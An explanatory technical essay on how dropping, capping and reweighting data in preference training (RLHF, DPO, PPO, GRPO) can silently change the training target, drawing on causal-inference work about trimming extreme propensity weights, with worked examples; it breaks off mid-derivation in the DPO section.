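# How clipping, masking and reweighting change what preference training optimizes for

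## How preference training works and what an estimand is

In preference training, people compare a language model's responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with making ChatGPT's success possible. This training is often unstable. The loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the data, jumps or diverges, and engineers respond by dropping some of the data, capping its influence or giving it less weight. Statisticians do much the same with extreme weights in surveys and medical studies, which can change the quantity they estimate. Whether this also happens in preference training depends on which data lose influence and why.

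Suppose a team trains on 100,000 comparisons and the loss spikes every few hundred steps. An engineer traces the spikes to about 3,000 comparisons on which the model's predictions are confidently wrong, and removes them. Nobody reads the removed comparisons. The loss curve becomes smooth, and accuracy on held-out comparisons rises, partly because the team applied the same filter to the held-out set. If the removed comparisons were misclicks, the team has cleaned its data. But if most of them came from two annotators who like short answers, or from medical questions, the team has unintentionally changed whose preferences the model learns, or on which prompts it learns them.

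### Preference records and the reward model

A preference record consists of a prompt, an annotator, two responses, and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. The usual formal version leaves out the annotator. For example, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes each record in the standard dataset as a prompt, two responses, and a binary label.

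That omission matters because people disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, using labels from about 40 contractors. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money, most comparisons got a label from only one of them. With one label per comparison and no name attached, a careless click can't be distinguished from a sincere minority opinion.

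To get from labels to something a computer can maximize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers the first response to the second depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by one, and 95% when it is higher by three. Adding the same amount to every reward on a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

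A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Read aloud: for each record, take the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice, take its logarithm, average over all records, and flip the sign. A choice that the model gave even odds costs 0.69. A choice that it gave 5% costs 3.0, which is why confident mistakes make spikes.

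The average in that formula counts every record once, but practical choices can change this even when no one thinks of them as weights. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation. It also gave a ranking of nine the same total weight as a ranking of four, instead of the six times as much it would have had in the shuffled pool.

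### From rewards to a policy

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The policy is trained to maximize its average reward over the prompts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is still accurate.

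This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes a response about 7 times as probable relative to other responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so small errors in the reward can change the policy a great deal.

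Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around. If every reward function has its own best policy, then every policy has a reward function for which it is best, and one can fit the policy to the labels directly. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

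where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is the reward-model loss again, except that the reward of a response is now $s_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model did.

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each record's gradient by the probability that the current model gives to the wrong order of the two responses, and that the generated text can degenerate without this factor. The factor doesn't change the training target, because it is the slope of the loss, and the loss still counts every record once. Multiplying the loss itself by an extra factor can change the target.

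The older route to a policy, and still a common one, is to sample responses and learn from their scores. The policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is the average of

$$\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over sampled responses. In words: make each sampled response more probable in proportion to its advantage $\hat{A}$, or less probable if the advantage is negative. The advantage measures how much better the response scored than a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, the good response sits 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. GRPO then also divides by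 the group's standard deviation, which affects how much each prompt counts.

Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces noise in the gradient, provably without changing the training target. As Lambert explains, such a baseline drops out of the expected gradient. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so pushing every response up by the same amount cancels out on average.

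One more quantity comes up constantly. Sampling is expensive, so PPO and GRPO take several steps on each batch, and by the second step the responses come from a policy slightly older than the one in training. The remedy is an importance weight, the probability of a sample under the wanted distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

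An average over samples from $p$ equals a weighted average over samples from $q$, where a sample gets more weight if $q$ produces it less often than $p$ does. Here $p$ is the current policy and $q$ is the older one. PPO and GRPO clip the probability ratio $p/q$.

Much of the evidence about clipping, masking and reweighting comes from training that involves no annotators. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training project, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. A verifiably correct response gets a fixed reward, and any other response gets zero. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who judges it, so weights cannot change whose preferences count in this setting. They can still change which problems and which kinds of solution the model learns from. Results from mathematics therefore apply to human preferences only where the reasoning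 behind them doesn't depend on people agreeing.

### Estimand, estimator, bias and variance

An estimand is the quantity that a researcher wants to find, defined before choosing any data or method. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, in *What is Your Estimand?*, ask authors to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model." An estimator is a method for estimating that quantity from data. The same dataset can serve several estimands, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) stresses, so the data alone cannot determine which one a researcher should estimate. In clinical trials, where regulators' guidance has made the idea routine, an estimand has five components, and *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) lists the population first. "The share who prefer the longer answer" is not yet an estimand because it does not specify the population.

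Suppose a chat service has 100,000 users, 80,000 of whom write in English and 20,000 in other languages. Its managers want to know what share of all users prefer the longer of two answers. The true share is 40% among English writers and 80% among the others, or 48% overall. Their survey reaches 80 English writers but only two of the others, so the analyst weights each respondent by the number of users they represent, which is 1,000 for each English writer and 10,000 for each of the other two.

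Bias is the difference between the estimand and the estimator's average over many repetitions of the survey. Variance measures how widely the results spread around that average. The weighted estimate has no bias, because it averages 48%, which is the estimand. But it varies a lot from one survey to the next. If exactly 40% of the English writers prefer the longer answer, the overall figure is 52% when both of the other respondents prefer it, 42% when they split, and 32% when neither does. The standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, and those two respondents, out of 82, account for more than 60% of the variance.

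Dropping those two reduces the standard deviation to 5.5 points, but the estimate now averages 40%, which is eight points too low. With a hundred times as many respondents in each group, the standard deviation of the weighted estimate would fall to 0.7 points, while the trimmed estimate would still be eight points too low.

The trimmed estimate can also be described as an unbiased estimate of a different estimand, the share among English writers. Capping has a similar effect. If the analyst limits every weight to 2,000, the two respondents stay in, but the estimate centers on about 42%, the correct answer for a population in which fewer than 5% of users write in other languages. Nobody chose that population, but it is the implied target, meaning the population and objective that the actual weights correspond to.

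Trimming is tempting because its benefit is easier to see than the error it introduces. Repeating the survey reveals the scatter in its estimates but not the eight-point error, because nobody knows the true figure is 48%. Similarly, a loss curve shows instability but not whom the model is learning from. The weights in language-model training can also be far more extreme than those in the survey. If the current policy makes each token (a word or piece of a word) of a 500-token response 1% more probable than the old policy did, the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. In causal inference, large weights come from dividing by a small propensity score, the probability that someone with given characteristics receives a treatment, and trimming is a common response there too.

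This instability has been observed in experiments. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behavior got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit on the probability ratio, the average score was −0.39, below zero because training did worse than random on one task. With the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, the average was 0.82. The tasks didn't use annotators' preferences, so the result supports limiting the ratio but doesn't show how the limit affects the way a trained model represents those preferences.

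### Four things a weight can depend on

Dropping, capping and down-weighting all amount to multiplying a record's contribution by a weight $w$, which is 0 for a dropped record. The effect on the target depends on which part of the record determines $w$.

A weight may depend on the prompt alone, as when a team removes all questions longer than some limit. This leaves the annotators' split on each remaining prompt unchanged. A milder reweighting, which keeps every prompt at a positive weight, would not change the ideal policy if that policy could be optimal on every prompt separately. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) notes that the average over prompts does not affect the ideal policy in theory but is important in practice. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so when prompts call for conflicting changes to those parameters,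 training favors the prompts with more weight.

When a record's weight depends on who provided it, weighting can change the overall share that prefers each response. Suppose 80% of one group and 10% of another prefer response A to response B, and the groups are equally large. Overall, 45% prefer A, so B wins. Removing half of the second group's records raises A's share to 57%, so A wins. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for a mixed population should maximize the average reward across types of user, and that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification. This ethical position is open to dispute, but it provides an explicit target to compare the actual weights with.

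The effect of weights that depend on the pair of responses is harder to judge. If a single reward function described everybody, such weights would make no difference given enough data, because the same rewards would fit every pair exactly. But people differ, and Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry choosers does not in general behave like one Bradley-Terry chooser. When it doesn't, a single reward function must fit some pairs badly, and the weights determine which. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user judge three responses, and raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% swaps DPO's order of the other two. The users' rewards stay the same, so DPO's order matches the order by average reward at 2% but not at 4%.

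Finally, a weight can depend on the label or the reward, which distorts the result even with one prompt, one pair and one population. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, and a filter discards half of the records that favor B. A's share becomes 70 out of 85, or 82%, and the fitted reward gap grows from 0.85 to 1.54. The filter in the opening example also depends on the label, because it removed comparisons on which the model was confidently wrong, and each would have stayed if the annotator had chosen the other response.

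In real data these four are correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A rule that removes niche medical prompts also removes data on the experts' preferences, even though it doesn't filter by annotator. Without an annotator field, nobody can check afterwards how much of that data was lost.

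### What counts as a silent change

*Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025), a paper on a method for estimating causal effects, distinguishes the estimand a study's objective calls for, the one its analysis addresses, and the one its authors describe when they interpret the result. The distinction also applies to preference training, where a change of target is silent when the weights move the analysis to a different population or objective but the team still describes the old one.

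Unlike a change in the estimand, ordinary estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, like the scatter in the weighted survey. A useful test for any trick is therefore whether it would still change the answer with unlimited data. The baseline in policy-gradient training would not, but the swapped order in DPO would. Shirali and colleagues emphasize that the DPO problem remains even with complete coverage and infinite data.

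A declared change can fail the same test and still be legitimate. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list their labelers (mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia), themselves (they wrote the instructions), and the OpenAI customers who sent in the prompts. They add that these customers do not represent everyone the models affect. They also report telling labelers to skip inputs whose task was very unclear, which filters the prompts. These disclosures tell readers which group the model was aligned to, even if they think it is the wrong one.

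They also measured part of the downside of this choice. They split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. So swapping one such labeler for another seems to matter little. But the labelers were all contractors who had passed the same screening test, so this check doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of people unlike them.

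The test of unlimited data can miss a rule's effect because training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, often well before the model has converged. A rule that would make no difference at convergence may still have changed the model by the time training stops. For rules that act on the path of training, such as limits on how far the policy may move in one update, we need an experiment as well as a proof to determine whether this happens.

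## Causal inference: dropping or capping extreme propensity weights

Researchers often have to estimate a treatment's effect from the records of patients whose doctors decided who got it. Treated and untreated patients then differ from the start, so comparing them directly mixes the treatment's effect with those differences. Weighting the records can separate the two, but a few weights may be enormous, and analysts commonly drop or cap them. Because the estimand is a simple average, we can calculate exactly how much dropping or capping each changes it.

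In this example, doctors give a drug to some patients in two strata, and higher outcomes are better. Stratum A contains 90% of patients. Doctors give the drug to half of them, so their propensity score is 0.5. The average outcome in A is 0 without the drug and 1 with it. Stratum B contains the other 10%, and doctors give the drug to only 2% of them. The average outcome in B is 10 without the drug and 15 with it. The drug therefore adds 1 in A and 5 in B, and the average treatment effect over all patients is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

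The average outcome is 0.73 lower for treated patients than for untreated patients, which makes the drug look harmful. This happens because nearly all the treated patients come from A, where outcomes are low, while 18% of the untreated patients come from B, where outcomes are high.

### Inverse probability weighting

The standard repair, which Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, trace back to survey research, weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment that the patient actually received. Let $Z$ be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the outcomes a patient would have with and without the drug, and let $e(X)$ be the propensity score of a patient with characteristics $X$. Then

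$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Z\,Y}{e(X)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Pr(Z=1 \mid X)\;\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid X]}{e(X)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)].$$

The first step assumes unconfoundedness, which means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the doctors' choices are unrelated to how the patients would fare. In the second step, the probability of treatment cancels the score in the denominator, which requires that the score is never zero. The same argument with $1-e(X)$ recovers $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ from the untreated patients, and the difference between the two averages is the average treatment effect.

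In the example, a treated patient in A gets a weight of 2 and a treated patient in B gets a weight of 50. Treated A patients are 45% of the sample and treated B patients are 0.2%, so the weighted average for the treated is 0.45 × 2 × 1 + 0.002 × 50 × 15 = 2.4. The weighted average for the untreated is 1.0, all of it from B. The difference is 1.4, which is the true average effect.

The price is variance. Suppose outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, with variance $v$. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, show that an efficient estimate of the average effect in a sample of $N$ people then has a variance of about

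$$\frac{v}{N}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{e(X)\,(1-e(X))}\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets equals 4 for a patient with a score of 0.5 and 51 for one with a score of 0.02. Stratum B has a tenth of the patients but accounts for 59% of the variance.

In a study of 1,000 patients, about 100 belong to B, and on average two of those get the drug, each standing in for 50 people. The weighted estimate therefore depends heavily on how many B patients happen to be treated. It is about 0 with none, 0.7 with one, 1.4 with two and 2.6 with four. Estimating the propensity scores from the sample instead of using the true ones removes part of this scatter, but there is a 13% chance that nobody in B gets the drug, and then no choice of weights can fix the estimate.

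A larger study would help here, because 100,000 patients would include about 200 treated ones from B, but more data doesn't always help. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poor overlap that arises by chance in a sample from structural violations, where the treatment groups differ systematically because of the population itself. In the extreme case, some people can never receive one of the treatments. *Causal inference in absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020) mentions a study of breastfeeding whose target population includes infants of mothers who cannot breastfeed. No amount of data can reveal the effect on those infants, and it is unclear why that effect would be of interest.

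### Keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9

Researchers had long used ad hoc rules to drop people with extreme propensity scores. Crump and colleagues asked which subset of people would allow the most precise estimate. Dropping people raises the variance by shrinking the sample, but it also removes the people who contribute most to the variance. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, the variance is lowest when the sample keeps each person whose value of $1/(e(1-e))$, where $e$ is their propensity score, is at most twice the average among the people kept. The factor is two because the variance is proportional to the sum of these values divided by the square of the number of people. Adding 1% more people raises the square by about 2%, so the variance falls if the sum rises by less than that.

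This amounts to keeping only scores between some cutoff $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. In the example, B's value of 51 is far more than twice A's value of 4, so the rule drops B. This removes a tenth of the sample but roughly halves the variance. The best cutoff depends on how the scores are distributed, but 0.1 works nearly as well for a wide range of distributions. In the cases that Crump and colleagues calculated, it never gave a variance more than 4% above the minimum. The rule doesn't depend on outcomes, so an analyst can't use it to steer the result.

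Without stratum B, the estimate centers on 1.0, the effect in A, however large the study. Crump and colleagues, whose paper's full title ends with "by Changing the Estimand", define a new quantity, the average effect in the subpopulation where it is easiest to estimate. They don't present the trimmed result as an approximation to the effect on everyone.

They tried the method on a dataset about job training. The 185 trainees had earned about $1,500 on average in the year before the program, while the 2,490 people in the comparison group, who came from a national survey, had earned about $19,000. The best cutoff was 0.066, which left 312 of the 2,675 people. They calculated that this lowered the variance by a factor of 160,000, mostly because hardly anyone in the survey resembled a trainee, which made the effect for the full sample very hard to estimate. The estimates for the various target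 populations differed widely, and some had opposite signs, but their standard errors were also large.

Other researchers trim without saying that they are now answering a different question. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) notes that trimming "implicitly redefines the estimand of interest". *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) is more critical and argues that analysts who ignore the bias from trimming have to change the target estimand and reinterpret their result, whether or not they intended to.

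### Overlap weights

A cutoff treats a patient with a score of 0.101 as a full member of the study and a patient with 0.099 as irrelevant. Li and colleagues offer a gradual alternative, which they derive from a general recipe. Choose any non-negative function $h(x)$ of a person's characteristics, and weight treated people by $h(x)/e(x)$ and untreated people by $h(x)/(1-e(x))$. Both groups then represent the same population, the original one with each kind of person multiplied by $h(x)$, and their difference estimates the average effect in that population:

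$$\tau_h = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h(X)\,\tau(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(X)]},$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the effect for people with characteristics $x$. Setting $h=1$ for everyone gives inverse probability weighting. Setting it to 1 inside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 and to 0 outside gives trimming.

Setting $h(x) = e(x)(1-e(x))$ gives overlap weights. Each treated person gets the weight $1-e(x)$ and each untreated person gets $e(x)$, so each person's weight is the probability of the treatment they did not get. No weight can exceed 1, and the analyst has no cutoff to choose. Li and colleagues prove that, if outcomes are equally noisy, no other choice of $h$ gives a smaller variance in large samples. Crump and colleagues had derived the same weights but regarded the resulting population as a statistical convenience. Li and colleagues argue that it is of interest in its own right.

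In the example, B's share of the target population falls from 10% to 0.9%, and the effect is 1.03, so overlap weighting excludes stratum B almost as thoroughly as the cutoff does. Among the people a cutoff would keep, however, overlap weights favor those with scores near 0.5. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (Yang and Ding, 2017) points out that they therefore don't estimate the average effect in the group left after trimming. The paper proposes keeping that group as the target and replacing the sharp cutoff with a very steep curve. This lets analysts account for error in the estimated scores, which may have put some people on the wrong side of the cutoff.

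### Capping

Capping looks milder than trimming, because everyone stays in the study. Suppose the analyst limits every weight to 10 and, as is usual, divides by the sum of the weights in each group. Only the treated patients in B are affected, and their weight drops from 50 to 10. The treated average becomes

$$\frac{0.45 \times 2 \times 1 \;+\; 0.002 \times 10 \times 15}{0.45 \times 2 \;+\; 0.002 \times 10} = \frac{1.2}{0.92} \approx 1.30.$$

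The untreated average is still 1.0, so the estimated effect is about 0.30. The drug adds 1 in one stratum and 5 in the other, so its average effect is at least 1 in any population made up of the two. The capped estimate therefore isn't the effect in any such population.

This went wrong because the cap changed only the treated group. B patients now make up 2.2% of the weighted treated group but still 10% of the weighted untreated group, and they have much better outcomes with or without the drug. Matsouaka and Zhou point out that capping does not change the weights of untreated people whose scores are near zero, although these people may differ sharply from everyone else.

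*A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2024) divides the gap between an estimate and the original target into estimand mismatch, which comes from studying a different population, and statistical bias, which is the failure to estimate the effect even in that population. In the example, trimming has a mismatch of −0.4 and no statistical bias. For capping, the mismatch can be measured using the population that the treated group now represents, in which 2.2% of patients belong to B. The true effect in that population is 1.09, so the mismatch is −0.31. The remaining −0.78 is statistical bias, which comes from comparing that population with one containing more than four times as many B patients.

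| Method | B's share of treated group | B's share of untreated group | Estimated effect | Variance relative to full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.4% | 18% | −0.73 | 46% |
| Full inverse weights | 10% | 10% | 1.40 | 100% |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 51% |
| Overlap weights | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.03 | 51% |
| Weights capped at 10 | 2.2% | 10% | 0.30 | 49% |

The variances in the last column count only the noise in outcomes. Capping has a lower variance there than trimming or overlap weights, and using no weights has the lowest. Capping can beat overlap weights because their guarantee covers only methods that give the two groups the same population. Lowering the cap steadily moves the estimate back toward the unweighted comparison that the weights were supposed to correct. Any cap below about 35 gives an estimate under 1, and a cap close to 1 gives −0.73 again.

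Capping doesn't always cause this problem. In the survey with two respondents who did not write in English, capping still gave the right share for some population, because a survey takes only one average. A comparison between two groups can also give a correct effect for some population if the analyst reduces the matching weights in the other group. Liu and colleagues list capping with a single function $h$ for both groups, which falls in proportion to the score below the cutoff. In the example, this lowers the weight of untreated B patients from about 1 to 0.2 and gives 1.09, the correct effect for a population with 2.2% from B. Matsouaka and Zhou's table gives capping a function that differs between treated and untreated people, which is closer to simply replacing the large weights. Engineers also cap importance weights in model training, where it also matters whether the cap reduces the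 weights evenly across the things being compared.

### Double robustness and how trimming removes it

Many analysts don't rely on weights alone. They also fit an outcome model, which predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, and use the weights to correct its errors. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, give a formula for the estimated average outcome under treatment that amounts to

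$$\text{average of } \hat\mu_1(X) \;+\; \text{average of } \frac{Z}{\hat e(X)}\,\big[\,Y-\hat\mu_1(X)\,\big],$$

where both averages run over the whole sample and $\hat\mu_1$ is the outcome model's prediction for a treated person. The average without treatment has the same form. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero and the second term vanishes, whatever the weights. If the scores are right, the second term is an unbiased estimate of the model's average error and cancels it. The estimator therefore needs only one of the two models to be right, a property called double robustness, and some methods for training on user feedback borrow it.

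Suppose that in the example the outcome model predicts 1 for every treated patient, which is right in A and 14 too low in B. The predictions average 1.0, but the true average is 2.4. Weighting the errors of the treated B patients adds the missing 1.4, since these patients are 0.2% of the sample and each has a weight of 50 and an error of 14 (0.002 × 50 × 14 = 1.4). Trimming the large weights while keeping the predictions for everyone removes this correction. The treated average then stays at 1.0 and the estimated effect is 0, which is wrong for A, for B and for every mixture of them. Trimming would have done no harm if the outcome model had been right.

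*Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (2026) shows that this happens in general. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 10,000 units each for a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of such datasets. With correct scores and a wrong outcome model, the intervals did so 93.8% of the time without trimming. Trimming at a cutoff of 0.05 lowered this to 71%, and at 0.10 to 34%. With wrong scores and a correct outcome model, trimming did not harm coverage.

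The average effect in the simulation was zero for units of every kind, so it was zero in any subgroup that trimming could have left. The trimmed intervals can therefore be judged against zero even if trimming changed the estimand. The error arose because the procedure removed units only from the comparison group, which breaks the match between the groups, as capping did in the example.

So trimming estimates the effect for a real subgroup only when it removes the same kinds of people from both sides of the comparison, including from the predictions. This is easy to overlook when estimating the effect on the treated. *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity* (2023) defines trimming for this effect as dropping untreated people with propensity scores close to 1. Crump and colleagues' version also drops treated people above the cutoff.

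Yang and colleagues are more favorable to trimming. They simulated 500 people, a tenth of them treated, with poor overlap and a true effect of 1. When both models were correct, the doubly robust estimator had a root mean squared error of 2.31. Trimming at 0.05 cut that to 0.25, and overlap weights cut it to 0.20. When the outcome model was wrong but the propensity scores were correct, trimming cut the error from 4.06 to 0.26. They advise checking the overlap first and, if it is poor, moving to a population where it is adequate. But every simulated person had the same treatment effect, so moving to another population could not change the true effect. The results show how much noise trimming removes, but not what it does when effects differ between people.

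### Trimming without changing the estimand

Ma and colleagues want the lower variance of trimming without changing which effect is estimated. One of their applications asks whether taking part in a 401(k), an American employer retirement plan, increases savings. People choose whether to take part, so directly comparing participants with non-participants would mislead. They instead use eligibility, which the employer determines, and estimate the effect on people who take part if they are eligible and otherwise don't. Here the propensity score is the probability of being eligible, given income, age, marital status and family size.

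The full sample has 9,910 households. Two of them were ineligible although their estimated propensity scores were about 0.97 and 0.99, which gave them weights near 31 and 98. The ordinary doubly robust estimate was that taking part lowers a household's net financial assets by $13,042. This was not strong evidence of a loss, since the confidence interval ran from about −$45,000 to +$19,000. Removing the direct influence of those two households was enough to reverse the sign, and the corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864.

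The correction estimates what the trimmed records would have contributed. For the average outcome under treatment, let $p$ be a person's propensity score, and let $R$ be the outcome model's error for treated people and zero for everyone else. The doubly robust correction is then the average of $R/p$. Let $m(p)$ be the average of $R$ among people with score $p$. Trimming at $\alpha$ drops the average of $m(p)/p$ over people with scores below $\alpha$, which is hard to estimate because $p$ is nearly zero there.

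What saves the method is that $m(p)$ goes to zero as well. If the scores are right, nobody with a score of zero gets the treatment, so $R$ is zero for all such people. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero at every score. A smooth curve that starts at zero is nearly a straight line close to zero, so $m(p)/p$ is close to the slope of that line, $m'(0)$, which is an ordinary finite number. The corrected average is

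$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,p_i \ge \alpha}\frac{R_i}{p_i} \;+\; \hat m'(0)\times\big(\text{share of people with } p_i<\alpha\big).$$

Ma and colleagues estimate the slope by fitting a cubic curve to $R$ across the whole range of scores, and they correct the sums of the weights in a similar way. The information about people at the edge then comes from a trend across many people instead of from one or two enormous weights. In the simulation where coverage had fallen to 34%, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In four applications, the ordinary method's standard errors were 1.8 to 6.6 times as large as the corrected ones.

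The method depends on the trend continuing to the edge. In the two-stratum example, it would need a slope of 14 to restore the missing 1.4, but it couldn't find that slope because the patients have only two different scores, and two points don't determine a cubic. Ma and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate against the cutoff and advise caution where the estimate is unstable. In the 401(k) data, it was stable for cutoffs between 0.03 and 0.10. Liu and colleagues note that earlier corrections of this type work when poor overlap is an accident of the sample, but not when some people could never have received the treatment.

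When a correction for the bias from trimming isn't credible, an analyst can still bound that bias. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) computes worst-case limits on it, given explicit assumptions about how much the people outside the overlap region may differ from those inside it. The analyst keeps the original estimand, and the interval widens to reflect the uncertainty about the people outside the region.

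### Is the narrower question worth answering?

Defenders of trimming argue that a precise estimate for part of the population can be more useful than a very imprecise one for all of it. Crump and colleagues compare trimming to randomized trials, which people trust because the comparison within the trial is sound, even though the volunteers are often unrepresentative. If the question is whether a drug harms anyone, a precise estimate for one group may settle it. They also recommend reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the imprecise one for the full population.

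Li and colleagues question whether the average effect over everyone should be the default target. That average describes switching the entire population from one treatment to the other, which is rarely conceivable in medicine, and the people in a dataset often aren't a natural population anyway. Li and colleagues think guidance is most useful for patients whom doctors treat sometimes one way and sometimes the other. Yang and Ding give an uncontroversial example of narrowing the population. Patients with stage I breast cancer never received a particular chemotherapy, so clinicians redefined the study population as patients with stages II to IV.

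That redefinition is convincing partly because it can be stated in one line. A range of propensity scores usually takes longer to explain because the score combines many characteristics, and Matsouaka and Zhou point out that the people between two cutoffs are hard to describe to a layman. Two patients in that range may have nothing in common except similar scores. Crump and colleagues concede that it is difficult to argue that such a group is of intrinsic interest, and say they won't attempt to.

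Barnard and colleagues raise the same objection to overlap weights and question the medical rationale for them. A propensity score near 0.5 may mean that doctors are unsure which treatment is better, but it may also mean that they distribute a treatment unfairly between demographic groups. In that case, patients with such scores aren't the ones for whom the guidelines are unclear.

The overlap population also changes with how often people are treated. Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights*, simulated 10,000 people twice, with the same distribution of characteristics and the same treatment effects, and changed only how likely people were to receive the treatment. The average effect over everyone was 54.75 both times. The effect in the overlap population was 69.87 when 17% of people got the treatment and 38.79 when 83% did. Two hospitals with identical patients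 could therefore correctly report very different overlap effects for the same drug if they prescribe it at different rates.

These objections apply more to choosing the population by propensity score than to narrowing it. An earlier analysis of the 401(k) data kept only households with incomes between $10,000 and $200,000, because eligibility was rare outside that range. Households can easily check whether they belong to that group. In this restricted sample, the correction by Ma and colleagues still reduced standard errors, but only by a factor of 1.35 to 1.7, since the income limits had already removed much of the problem with extreme weights. Matsouaka and Zhou cite methods that search for such rules automatically, for instance by fitting a small decision tree to the trimmed group, but warn that this isn't always feasible when the data contain many variables of different types.

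## Direct preference optimization: giving comparisons unequal weight

Capping failed in the drug example because it shrank the weights on only one side of a comparison. Preference data also have two sides, since some labels on a pair favor one response and some favor the other. Weighting both kinds of label equally has a very different effect on DPO from weighting them unequally.

### When a weight cancels

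Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses to the same prompt, and a share $q$ of them prefer the first. Let $u$ be the model's margin, which is the first response's DPO reward minus the second's, so that the model predicts a share of $\sigma(u)$. If labels for the first response get weight $g^+$ and labels for the second get $g^-$, the average loss on this pair is

$$-\,q\,g^{+}\log\sigma(u)\;-\;(1-q)\,g^{-}\log\sigma(-u).$$

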